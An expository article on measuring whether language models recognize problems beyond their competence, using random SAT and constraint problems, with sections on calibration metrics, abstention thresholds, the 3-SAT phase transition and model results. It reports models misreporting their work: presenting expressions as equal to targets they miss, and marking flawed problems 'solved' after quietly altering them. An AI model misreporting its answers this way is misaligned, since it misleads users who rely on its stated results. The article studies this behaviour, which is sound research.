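# Testing whether language models recognize problems beyond their competence, using random constraint problems

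## What counts as recognizing that a problem is beyond one's competence?

Large language models are programs that have learned to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text. People use them to answer questions, write software and prove theorems. Any such model solves some problems reliably and fails at others nearly every time. Whether it can tell the two kinds apart is a separate question, and it matters to anyone who relies on the answers, because a wrong answer does much less harm if it comes with a warning than if it looks just like a right one.

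Random constraint problems offer a way to test whether a model recognizes problems beyond its competence. A constraint problem has variables and conditions on their values, and the task is to find values that meet every condition or show that none exist. In the best-known kind, Boolean satisfiability (SAT), each variable is either true or false, and each condition, or clause, is a short list of alternatives such as "x is true or y is false", at least one of which must hold. A computer can generate unlimited new instances (particular formulas, in the case of SAT) by drawing clauses at random, so a model can be tested on instances whose answers it cannot have memorized. Another program can check the answers, and the experimenter can make the instances easier or harder.

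Before testing whether a model recognizes problems beyond its competence, researchers have to decide what counts as passing, which isn't obvious. In the Countdown puzzle, the player combines a handful of numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target, using each number at most once. *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, received the numbers 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9 and the target 0.3. The model tried several approaches, then presented an expression as equal to 0.3, though the expression equals 0.6.

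Guan and colleagues suggest that the model should have replied "I cannot reach 0.3 with the given numbers". But the target is within reach:

$$\frac{9}{5} - \frac{1+8}{6} = 1.8 - 1.5 = 0.3$$

So the suggested reply is acceptable as a report of the model's own efforts but makes a false claim about the numbers. The same is true of another example, in which a model was given eight numbers and the target 275. After more than 50 failed attempts, it offered an expression equal to 280 and insisted that it equaled 275. This puzzle also had a solution: 3 × 97 + 37 + 51 + 3 − 66 − 38 − 3. Both models were wrong and overconfident, but declaring either puzzle impossible would also have been wrong.

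### Four cases

If a model has worked on a problem for a while without results, four different situations could explain why.

An instance may have no solution, in which case "unsatisfiable" is the correct answer. For example, no assignment satisfies all four of the clauses "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y", because two true-or-false variables allow only four assignments and each clause excludes a different one. A model that answers "unsatisfiable" for good reasons has solved the instance rather than declined to solve it.

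The question may lack information that the answer depends on, as when someone pastes in a formula and loses the last three clauses. More computation can't fix that, so the useful reply points out the gap. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, requires such a reply on a set of defective questions removed from its main test. A solver gets credit for explaining why the question has no well-defined answer as written. Giving a specific answer counts as an error, and so does refusing without addressing the mathematics.

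A problem may have a solution that this model cannot find, as with both Countdown puzzles, at least on the attempts described. The honest reply in that case is "I could not solve this", which is a statement about the model.

A problem may also have an answer that no feasible method can find. Computer scientists distinguish two such cases, which *Turing or Cantor* (2026) compares: for an undecidable problem no algorithm exists, while for an intractable one an algorithm exists but needs too many steps or too much memory. Only intractability matters for a formula with finitely many variables, since trying every assignment eventually settles it. But with 300 variables there are 2³⁰⁰ assignments, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good solvers avoid most of that work on many formulas but still get stuck on some. "Feasible" must also mean feasible with current methods, so a better algorithm can make an infeasible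 instance feasible.

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, make some of the same distinctions. They separate prompts that break a formal rule (the cotangent of −540° is undefined, yet models sometimes return 0), questions whose answer is missing from the supplied evidence, and questions with a false premise. They warn against combining these in one "unanswerable" category because researchers use different methods for each class to establish the right answer and build the matching answerable questions.

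The most damaging confusion in constraint problems is between "unsatisfiable" and "I cannot tell". "Unsatisfiable" is a claim about the formula that needs an exhaustive search or a proof to support it. "I cannot tell" is an abstention, in which the model explicitly declines to answer because it judges that it cannot do so reliably, and it leaves open whether the formula is satisfiable. A failed search looks much the same whether no solution exists or the model missed one, so it is easy to conclude from the failure that none exists.

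Some models start reporting that no solution exists when problems become too hard for them. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to find an outcome that meets certain stability conditions given a set of preferences. They could return an empty set to signal that no such outcome exists. Several models that rarely returned the empty set on instances of size 10 did so far more often at size 30, where the problems were beyond their ability. This behavior scores well on instances that have no solution but produces many wrong answers on instances that have one, and those wrong answers revealed the pattern. If a test contained only unsatisfiable formulas, giving up would be scored as correctly recognizing that no solution exists.

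Graders can also blur the cases. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) studies whether models notice unsolvable mathematics problems in several languages. It tells its grading model to label a reply "unsolvable" if the solver concluded that the problem was impossible, contradictory or missing information. Read literally, those instructions would put a solver that tries, fails and admits it in the other class, "solved", because it never concluded that the problem itself was at fault. That may be good enough for testing whether models spot defective questions, but it would hide the behaviour that matters here.

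The reply options also matter. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave models mechanics problems, half of them made impossible by a changed value or assumption, and required each reply to carry the status "solved" or "cannot solve". Three recent models failed to reject the flawed problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the model stated the flaw, quietly answered a corrected version and still reported "solved". Yang and Wang later retested four models with "flawed" in place of "cannot solve" and asked them to explain the defect. Rejections rose significantly for three of the four, although three also solved fewer of the valid problems. "Cannot solve" is an odd label for a problem the model has just diagnosed correctly, but the retest changed both the label and the instructions, so their effects can't be separated.

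The obvious remedy is to offer separate replies, as *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does in a training method with one tag for problems that contradict themselves and another for problems beyond the model's capacity. However, the method assigns the "unsolvable" tag to contradictory problems that are easy for the model and the "beyond capacity" tag to solvable problems that are hard for it, so it assigns no reply to a contradictory problem whose contradiction the model cannot find. Such cases will be very common with random formulas. A model that cannot establish that such a formula is unsatisfiable ought to abstain, even though "unsatisfiable" would have been correct.

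### Competence as a success rate

A model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on another, so the problem isn't always clearly within or beyond its competence. Models choose their words partly at random, and small changes in a problem's wording can lead them to wrong answers. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, describe a competition problem that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered correctly. They then gave it the same problem in seven other forms, for instance with the premises reordered or as a dialogue. It answered two correctly and three incorrectly, and gave no usable answer to the other two.

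Competence on an instance is therefore best taken as a rate, the share of repeated attempts in which the model solves it:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j$$

where x is the instance, N the number of attempts, and c_j is 1 if attempt j succeeds and 0 otherwise. Model difficulty is one minus this share. The rate belongs to a particular model under particular conditions. A model with a budget of 2,000 tokens (the word fragments in which it reads and writes) may run out of room on a formula that it would solve with 50,000. A model that can run code may hand the formula to a SAT solver and be done in a second. "This model cannot solve formulas with 100 variables" is an unfinished sentence until it names the budget and the tools.

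The competence boundary is the region where the success rate falls below some stated level. Guan and colleagues use one half, though other levels would be just as reasonable. A handful of attempts gives only a rough estimate of where the boundary lies. If a model solves an instance 40% of the time, it will still get more than half of eight attempts right in about 17% of cases, and the instance will be wrongly counted as within its competence.

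Success also needs a careful definition, because a model can get verdicts right by guessing. If half the formulas in a test are satisfiable, a coin flip gives the right verdict ("satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable") half the time, which places a model that understands nothing exactly at the boundary of competence. A witness, an assignment of values that satisfies every clause, is much harder to guess. A random assignment satisfies any one three-variable clause with probability 7/8, so on average over random formulas with 200 clauses, it satisfies them all with probability (7/8)²⁰⁰, less than one in a hundred billion.

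A problem that is hard for most models need not be hard for the one under test. Bao and colleagues define population difficulty as the share of a reference group M of models that get the problem p wrong:

$$\widehat{D}_M(p) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M} \mathbf{1}[\,m \text{ fails } p\,]$$

The competition problem above had a population difficulty of 0.75, but Qwen3-8B answered the original version correctly. If a model rates such a problem as hard, the rating is accurate for other models but may not hold for the model itself.

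### Awareness, and when to measure it

Difficulty awareness is the degree to which a model's reports or behaviour vary with its own chance of success on each instance. Relevant behaviour includes abstaining, working longer or using a tool. The definition does not require introspection. A model that lowers its confidence on long formulas has a crude form of difficulty awareness if those are the formulas it fails.

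A report can come at two points, and it means something different at each. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, distinguish in-advance confidence, which a model states before it attempts the task, from after-the-fact confidence in an answer it has already produced. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write the two as different probabilities. With x for the problem, z for the reasoning, ŷ for the answer and c = 1 for success, they are

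$$P(c=1 \mid x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(c=1 \mid x, z, \hat{y})$$

A forecast should be judged against the model's success rate over many attempts, and confidence in a finished answer against whether that answer is correct. The two can differ widely without either being wrong. Suppose a model solves a formula one time in ten, so a forecast of 10% is exactly right. If it finds an assignment on the next attempt and checks it against every clause, it should then be close to 100% confident. Because checking an assignment is routine, that confidence doesn't show whether the model knew beforehand that the formula was hard. Only the forecast can help avoid wasting computation on a hopeless attempt.

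Models that reason at length can solve a short problem in their hidden reasoning before they state a forecast, which makes it hard to separate a forecast made before an attempt from a judgment made after it. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the reasoning budget of such models to zero in their single-step tests.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives a 70% chance of success on each of a group of instances, it should succeed on about 70% of them. Discrimination is how well a model's confidence ranks its successes above its failures. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes the difference as knowing the average error rate versus knowing which answers are wrong.

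The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the n predictions into M bins by stated confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of successes there, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Zero is perfect. The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the stated probability p_i and the outcome c_i:

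$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - c_i)^2$$

The Brier score, for which lower is better, rewards both calibration and resolution (how far success rates differ between groups defined by the model's confidence). *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score splits into a term for each of these and an uncertainty term that depends only on the overall success rate.

For discrimination alone the standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name is a relic of signal detection and the idea is simple. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one success and one failure at random, and bet that the success had the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting half:

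$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^{+} = p^{-})$$

Here p⁺ is the confidence on the success and p⁻ the confidence on the failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves it unchanged, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. That paper treats this as a weakness for deployment, where people need the values themselves to be meaningful. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC for the same property, because models' self-reported confidences are often badly scaled while their order may still carry information. The second view is more useful for testing awareness, since a model that reliably gives lower confidence to the instances it fails has detected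 some difference between them and the instances it solves, whatever the exact values.

A model that is poor at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones must withhold many correct answers to reduce its errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* simulates a model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71, about the average found in the literature. To reduce the error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers, the model must also withhold 52% of its correct ones. This loss becomes negligible only when the AUROC reaches about 0.95.

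### When to abstain

Whether a model should answer depends on what a mistake costs. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. A model whose chance of being right is p then expects to earn

$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

from answering. This beats the zero for abstaining when p(1 + λ) > λ, so the rule is to answer only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A penalty of λ = 1 gives a threshold of 50%, λ = 3 gives 75%, and λ = 9 gives 90%. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) instead choose a threshold t, set the penalty at t/(1 − t), and state it in the question.

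Most benchmarks set the penalty λ to zero. They score an abstention the same as a mistake, so a guess with any chance of success can only help. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini because it answered nearly every question, but it got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors. If a model never declines on a test that does not reward declining, this is therefore poor evidence that it cannot recognize problems beyond its competence, since it may recognize them and guess anyway. The experimenter has to state the penalty, and preferably vary it to see whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises.

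Abstaining a lot is no proof of awareness either. Guan and colleagues sort outcomes by whether the model answers and whether the problem lies within its competence, and two error rates follow: the share of problems beyond the model that it answers anyway, and the share within its reach that it refuses. A model that refused at random would refuse both kinds of problem equally often, so it could lower one error rate only by raising the other. (What models actually do when they face this choice is a matter for later sections.)

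### A worked example

Three hypothetical models, Flat, Exact and Inflated, are each given 100 instances, 50 easy and 50 hard. Each solves 90% of the easy instances and 10% of the hard ones, for 45 easy successes and 5 hard ones. The models differ only in the confidence they state beforehand. Flat always reports 50%. Exact reports 90% on easy instances and 10% on hard ones. Inflated reports 95% on easy instances and 85% on hard ones. Each model then applies the abstention rule to its stated confidence.

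| Model | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Payoff, λ = 1 | Payoff, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (50%, 50%) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact (90%, 10%) | 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 40 | 30 |
| Inflated (95%, 85%) | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0 | −100 |

The AUROC of 0.90 comes from counting pairs of one success and one failure. With 50 of each, there are 2,500 pairs. In 45 × 45 = 2,025 of them, the success is easy and the failure is hard, so the ranking is right. In 450 pairs, the instances are both easy or both hard, and these ties count half, adding 225. In the remaining 25, the ranking is wrong. The total is 2,250 out of 2,500.

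Exact's forecasts match its success rates perfectly, but they don't identify which five of the easy instances it will fail. No forecast that can only sort these instances into easy and hard will do better. Confidence stated after the attempt could score higher, because it can be based on an inspection of the answer.

At λ = 1, Exact earns 40 points by answering only the 50 easy instances, with 45 right and 5 wrong. Inflated answers all 100 and earns 0, because its gains and losses cancel. Barkan and colleagues used the same stakes, offering models coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, with an even chance that the model could do the job. A model that accepted or declined every contract would earn nothing on average, so it could expect a profit only by choosing well. When the penalty rises to λ = 3, Inflated loses 100 points, by far the worst result in the table.

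Yet Inflated's percentages, though useless as stated, are easy to correct. Someone with a record of its past results could read every 95% as 90% and every 85% as 10%. Inflated would then earn exactly what Exact earns, because its reports already contained the necessary information.

Flat needs no rescaling because its calibration error is already zero. It solves half of the instances it gets and reports 50% confidence on every one, whether easy or hopeless. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the general result that constant confidence equal to overall accuracy always yields an ECE of zero. At λ = 1, Flat's confidence is exactly at the threshold, and it earns zero whether it answers everything or nothing. Good calibration alone therefore does not show that a model recognizes which problems are beyond it.

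## What makes a random constraint problem easy or hard?

The worked example above simply assumed 50 easy instances and 50 hard ones. With random constraint problems an experimenter can make such instances to order. The best-studied kind is 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which every clause has exactly three literals, a literal being a variable or its negation. Here is a formula with four variables and six clauses:

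1. w or x or y
2. w or x or not y
3. w or not x or z
4. w or not x or not z
5. not w or not y or z
6. not w or x or y

Setting w, y and z to true and x to false satisfies all six clauses. A clause fails only when all three of its literals are false, so each clause rules out one eighth of the 16 possible assignments. Clause 1, for example, rules out the two in which w, x and y are all false. No two of these clauses happen to rule out the same assignment, so 4 of the 16 remain.

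3-SAT is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known method finds solutions quickly for every formula, and a method that did would also quickly solve hundreds of other problems. NP-completeness describes the hardest formulas, and a randomly drawn formula may be much easier.

### Counting solutions

A random formula has a fixed number of variables, n, and a fixed number of clauses, m. Each clause contains three different variables picked at random, each negated with probability one half. The ratio α = m/n is the clause density.

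Any given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, and there are 2ⁿ assignments, so the expected number of solutions is

$$E = 2^n\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^m = \left[\,2\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{\alpha}\right]^n$$

For 20 variables this gives:

| Clauses | Clause density | Expected number of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 348 |
| 85 | 4.25 | 12 |
| 120 | 6 | 0.1 |

Every satisfiable formula has at least one solution, so the probability that a formula is satisfiable can't exceed E. Once the bracket drops below 1, E shrinks towards zero as n grows and almost every formula is unsatisfiable. That happens at

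$$\alpha = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(8/7)} \approx 5.19$$

In fact, solutions disappear much earlier, at a density of about 4.267. At density 4.5, a formula with 1,000 variables has about 10⁴⁰ solutions on average, but almost all such formulas have none. The average comes entirely from rare formulas with enormous numbers of solutions.

Solutions are this unevenly spread because they come in bunches. If clauses are drawn at random from those a given assignment satisfies, three of the seven permitted patterns of negation leave a clause with only one true literal, so each variable supplies the only true literal in 3α/7 clauses on average. At density 4.267, about 16% of variables do so in no clause, and flipping any one of them gives another solution. *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k* (Ding, Sly and Sun, 2014) describes a refinement that counts only "locally maximal" solutions, for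 instance those in which no single variable can switch from false to true without violating a clause. Every satisfiable formula has at least one of these. For 3-SAT, the bound then comes from solving (7/8)^α (2 − e^(−3α/7)) = 1, which gives about 4.67, closer to the threshold but still too high.

The figure of 4.267, used in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025), comes instead from a 2006 paper by Mertens, Mézard and Zecchina. They calculated it with the cavity method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials that works out how the rest of a system responds when a small piece is removed. The calculation rests on unproved assumptions but agrees well with experiments.

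Mathematicians have proved only part of what physicists predicted about the threshold. Friedgut proved in 1999 that for clauses of any fixed length k, the change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable becomes abrupt as n grows, but his proof leaves open whether the location of the change shifts with n. For k = 2, the threshold is exactly 1 clause per variable. Ding and colleagues proved that for all sufficiently large k, a fixed threshold exists and lies where the physicists had predicted. Their theorem does not cover k = 3, the case that nearly everyone tests.

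### Backtracking search

The classic method for deciding whether a formula can be satisfied is DPLL, a backtracking search named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. The solver assigns a value to one variable, derives what follows, and tries the opposite value if it reaches a contradiction.

Suppose the solver starts on the formula above by guessing that w is false. Clauses 5 and 6 are then true and drop out. The other four shrink to "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or z" and "not x or not z". If x is false, the first two require y to be both true and false. If x is true, the last two require z to be both true and false. Both branches fail, so w must be true. Clauses 1 to 4 then drop out, leaving "not y or z" and "x or y". The solver guesses that x is false, which forces y to be true, which forces z to be true, and all six clauses are satisfied.

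*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) explains that modern solvers such as MiniSat add clause learning. After each contradiction, the solver works out which guesses caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination. Here it could record that w must be true and never return to the half of the search where w is false.

The work in a search is roughly the number of guesses the solver makes. When there are few clauses, there are many solutions, and most guesses are fine. When there are very many clauses, a wrong guess leads to a contradiction within a few steps, so the solver can discard a huge part of the search at once. Problems near the threshold are hard because they have few solutions or none, and too few clauses to expose a wrong guess early.

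Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor (1991), in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are*, observed this in graph colouring. A graph is a set of points, some joined by edges, and the task is to give each point one of q colours so that no two joined points share a colour. Joining points at random gives another random constraint problem, in which the average number of edges per point corresponds to clause density. Near the critical value, their program often backtracked, sometimes all the way to its first choice, because many near-solutions looked sound until they were almost complete.

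The contest between fewer solutions and earlier contradictions does not fully explain the peak. If it did, the peak should disappear when the number of solutions is held fixed, but Mammen and Hogg (1997) still found it for some search methods in *A New Look at the Easy-Hard-Easy Pattern of Combinatorial Search Difficulty*. They attributed the peak to the size of the smallest part of a problem that is unsolvable by itself. A search finds the contradiction quickly when that part is small, but may have to assign values to most variables first when it is large.

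### The easy-hard-easy pattern

The peak in difficulty is a well-replicated measurement. Cheeseman and colleagues found it in graph colouring, in satisfiability and in the search for a route that visits every point of a graph once, but their samples were small. They used 20 graphs per setting for the route problem, and when they estimated how often a colouring exists, they sampled no graphs in the transition region because those took too much computation to solve. Zhang and colleagues plot the peak for 3-SAT with 75 variables. The median number of guesses made by the solver MiniSat rises to a maximum near 4.26 clauses per variable and then falls, while the share of satisfiable formulas drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 across the same range.

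The threshold is less sharp at small n. By the bounds in the table above, up to about 12% of 20-variable formulas can be satisfiable at density 6, compared with at most about one in 50,000 formulas with 100 variables. A finite n has only a pseudo-threshold, such as the density at which half the formulas are satisfiable, and this shifts with n. The peak in computational effort also matters little when the problem is tiny. Hazra and colleagues used formulas with at most 10 variables, which have at most 1,024 assignments, so even their hardest formulas are trivial for a computer.

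The pattern describes how difficulty changes with density at a fixed n. If density instead stays fixed near the threshold and n grows, the number of backtracking steps grows exponentially, roughly as 2^(cn), where c depends on the density and the solver. With c = 1/20, for illustration, 100 variables would take 32 steps and 400 variables about a million. This exponential growth has been proved for unsatisfiable formulas, because a failed backtracking search amounts to a resolution proof, and such proofs grow exponentially with n at any fixed density above the threshold. Adding clauses lowers c, but the growth remains exponential, so a formula at density 8 is easy only compared with one of the same size at density 4.3.

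Density is also a poor predictor of how hard a single formula is. Gent and Walsh (1996) confirmed that random 3-SAT is typically hard at the transition, but also found regions where formulas are usually easy and occasionally extraordinarily hard. Median difficulty does not reflect these outliers, so an experimenter who needs hard instances has to run a solver on each one rather than rely on density.

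A sharp threshold does not by itself make a problem hard. 2-SAT has one at density 1, but a fast algorithm solves every 2-SAT formula. Cheeseman and colleagues wrongly reported that 2-SAT had no phase boundary, which fit their conjecture that such boundaries separate hard problems from easy ones.

### The shape of the solution set

Physicists looked for a deeper cause in how solutions are arranged. Define the distance between two assignments as the number of variables on which they differ. At low density, one can get from almost any solution to almost any other by changing a few variables at a time without leaving the set of solutions. As clauses accumulate, according to Krzakala, Montanari and colleagues (2007), in *Gibbs states and the set of solutions of random constraint satisfaction problems*, the set goes through three changes. It first breaks into an exponential number of clusters,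 far apart from one another. At the condensation point a handful of clusters comes to hold nearly all the solutions. Finally none are left. Their predicted locations are:

| Problem | Clustering | Condensation | No solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-SAT | 9.38 | 9.547 | 9.93 |
| 5-SAT | 19.16 | 20.80 | 21.12 |
| 6-SAT | 36.53 | 43.08 | 43.4 |
| 4 colours | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 colours | 14 | 14 | 15 |
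| 6 colours | 18 | 19 | 20 |

The SAT rows give clauses per variable. The colouring rows give edges per point, for random graphs in which every point has the same number of edges. These values are predictions from physics. *Solution space structure of random constraint satisfaction problems with growing domains* (2015) states that the first two changes coincide for 3-SAT.

Some variables in a cluster may be frozen, meaning that they take the same value in every solution of the cluster (Semerjian, 2007, *On the freezing of variables in random constraint satisfaction problems*). Freezing generally begins at a different density from clustering. As the density nears that point, changing one variable forces changes in a larger and larger group of others to satisfy the constraints again. This would defeat a method that improves an assignment a few variables at a time, and some researchers have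 conjectured that frozen variables are the main source of hardness.

Gamarnik (2021), in *The Overlap Gap Property*, doubts that conjecture, at least for long clauses. For large k, solutions exist up to a density of about 2^k ln 2, but all known efficient algorithms stop finding them near 2^k ln k / k, which is lower by a factor of roughly k/ln k. Clustering begins at about the density where the algorithms fail, so it is a more likely cause of hardness than condensation or the satisfiability threshold, which both occur at much higher densities. But clustering doesn't prove that a problem is hard. In a related problem, the symmetric binary perceptron, solutions cluster at every density, and algorithms still find some at low densities, as Gamarnik (2025) points out in *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel*. Most solutions there are isolated, but an algorithm can find one of the exceptions.

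### A gap that some algorithms cannot cross

The overlap gap property closes that loophole because it covers *all* solutions. A formula has this property if every two solutions are either close together (at distance ν₁ or less) or far apart (at distance ν₂ or more).

The property blocks any stable algorithm, meaning one whose output changes only a little when its input changes a little. Start with a random formula Φ₀ and redraw its clauses one at a time until the result, Φ_T, has nothing to do with the original. Let σ_t be the algorithm's solution to the formula after t steps. Suppose the gap holds for solutions of any two formulas along the way, and that solutions of Φ₀ and Φ_T are always far apart. Then

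$$d(\sigma_0,\sigma_0)=0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad d(\sigma_0,\sigma_T)\ge \nu_2$$

The distance from σ₀ therefore starts below the gap and ends above it. Since it can never lie inside the gap, it must jump by at least ν₂ − ν₁ at some step. A stable algorithm changes its output by less than that in one step, so the algorithm must fail on at least one of the formulas.

For random k-SAT with large k, a version of this argument that compares several solutions at once has been proved. It rules out stable algorithms above roughly the density where known efficient algorithms stop finding solutions. *Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness* (Gamarnik, Moore and Zdeborová, 2022) lists the methods that are stable for problems of this type, including approximate message passing, low-degree polynomials and shallow Boolean circuits. At the time, nobody had proved that all efficient algorithms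 fail, even assuming P ≠ NP.

The case for hardness is even weaker for 3-SAT. Survey propagation, an algorithm that grew out of the cavity method, does very well on satisfiable formulas with short clauses, and Gamarnik's 2021 article leaves open the possibility that it solves them all the way up to the satisfiability threshold. The peak in difficulty near 4.267 clauses per variable applies to backtracking search, so it doesn't show that satisfiable 3-SAT formulas near that ratio are hard for every method.

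### XORSAT

Random XORSAT shows how much a problem's difficulty depends on the method used to solve it. Each constraint requires either an odd or an even number of its variables to be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a constraint is an equation such as x + y + z = 1, where 1 + 1 counts as 0.

*Entropy landscape and non-Gibbs solutions in constraint satisfaction problems* (2008) notes that the clustering of solutions with frozen variables is a theorem for random XORSAT, not just a prediction. *Limits of Sequential Local Algorithms on the Random k-XORSAT Problem* (2024) proves that the overlap gap appears above a certain density. The gap appears at a lower density in the core of the instance, which excludes variables that occur in only one equation. Methods that fix variables one at a time by looking at each variable's neighbourhood have difficulty. Every sign of hardness in the last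 two subsections suggests that XORSAT should be hard.

Yet school algebra solves it. Adding x + y + z = 1 to x + y + w = 0 cancels x and y and leaves z + w = 1. Repeating such steps, which is Gaussian elimination, solves n equations in n variables in about n³ operations, or 27 million for n = 300. This is consistent with the theorem about stable algorithms because Gaussian elimination isn't stable. Changing one equation can change the values of variables far from it. *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (2024) makes the more general point that a problem can have this property and still be easy.

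### Planted instances

To generate satisfiable formulas too large for a solver, an experimenter can plant a solution. The experimenter picks a secret assignment, then draws clauses at random and keeps only those the assignment satisfies. This provides a known solution without any search, whatever the formula's size or density.

But planting makes the secret assignment easier to guess. Of the seven permitted patterns for a clause, three have one true literal, three have two and one has three, so on average 4/7 of literals agree with the secret assignment instead of half. A solver can therefore guess each variable's value by checking whether it appears more often plain or negated. For a variable that appears 13 times, about the average near the threshold, the guess is right about 70% of the time. With 150 appearances, it is right about 96% of the time, so a solver (or a language model) can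 do well on a very dense planted formula by counting. Planting also favours formulas with many solutions, since each solution is another assignment that could have been planted to produce the same formula.

Planted problems can still be hard at moderate densities. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah et al., 2025) uses a result for planted problems that include graph colouring. In a certain range of densities, the constraints contain enough information to recover part of the hidden solution, but no efficient algorithm can do so. This result also relies on a cavity prediction.

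### What this offers a tester

There are more than 10²⁰⁰ formulas with 20 variables and 85 different clauses, so someone testing a language model will not run out of new ones. A satisfying assignment is easy to check, but confirming that a formula is unsatisfiable takes a solver. Solvers can easily do this at the sizes in use. Zhang and colleagues, for example, drew 320 formulas with 75 variables at each of five densities and labelled them all with MiniSat.

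The tester can adjust difficulty by changing the number of variables, n, or the density, α. Raising n at a fixed density near the threshold makes the solver's work grow exponentially, while raising α at a fixed n makes the work rise to a peak and then fall. Changing α also changes the likely answer. A formula with 75 variables is almost certainly satisfiable at density 3.5 and almost certainly unsatisfiable at 5.5, so a model could get the verdict right just by counting clauses. Since the number of clauses is m = αn, raising either n or α also makes the formula longer, which may make it harder for a language model for reasons unrelated to search. The tester can separate length from density by holding m fixed. With 300 clauses, a formula is loosely constrained if it has 100 variables, critical if it has 70 and overconstrained if it has 50, but its length stays about the same.

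## Where do language models fail on random constraint problems?

In 2025 most language models still failed on random formulas small enough to solve by hand. Hazra and colleagues gave about 5,000 random 3-SAT formulas, with at most 10 variables and 110 clauses, to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1, the only reasoning model of the five. The main task was to find a satisfying assignment, or return an empty answer if none existed. One version of the prompt presented each formula as a restaurant order. The clause "x or y or not z" became a guest who likes nachos and ratatouille, dislikes pie, and is satisfied if the order includes a dish they like or leaves out one they dislike.

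The four ordinary models did well at low and high clause densities, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near the threshold of 4.267. Showing them three solved examples made no difference there. R1 was more accurate in this hard region than the others were in the easy ones. Near the threshold, the ordinary models' competence boundary was therefore below 10 variables.

The four ordinary models also did better on formulas with more solutions, while R1's accuracy hardly depended on the number of solutions. This suggests that the ordinary models were mostly making sensible guesses. A random assignment satisfies a formula with 20 clauses about 7% of the time on average, but one with 43 clauses only 0.3% of the time, so guessing and then fixing errors often works at low density but rarely near the threshold. GPT-4o's written reasoning is consistent with this, since it assigned values greedily and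 never backtracked. R1 did backtrack, but it sometimes stopped with branches unexplored, overlooked a clause (it considered 47 of 48), or kept using a value it had already withdrawn.

### A different pattern at 75 variables

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same easy-hard-easy pattern in larger formulas and did not find it. Their study covers 12 models, including GPT-5, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1 and four versions of Claude, and more than 2,700 3-SAT formulas. On the formulas with 75 variables, most models were right nearly every time at density 3.5 and wrong nearly every time at density 5 and above. Only GPT-5 and o1 kept their accuracy well above zero. The other models mostly answered "satisfiable" whatever the formula, so their accuracy followed the share of formulas that were satisfiable.

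The two studies conflict less than they seem to, partly because they compared different quantities with the solver's effort. Hazra and colleagues plotted accuracy, whereas Zhang and colleagues asked each model how many branching decisions it had made and found no peak in the replies near the threshold. These self-reported counts are weak evidence of how a model worked, and Zhang and colleagues left them out of their later analysis because they did not match the solver's.

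The accuracy curves themselves differ too, and a little bookkeeping explains how they can. At a given density, let s be the share of formulas that are satisfiable, w the model's success rate on those, and u its success rate on the unsatisfiable ones. Its accuracy is

$$A = s\,w + (1-s)\,u$$

At low density, s is close to 1, so accuracy is about w. At high density, s is close to 0, so accuracy is about u and depends only on how often the model answers "unsatisfiable". If the model seldom gives this answer, its accuracy falls towards zero and stays there, but if it gives the answer often, its accuracy recovers, whether or not it has proved that the problems are unsatisfiable.

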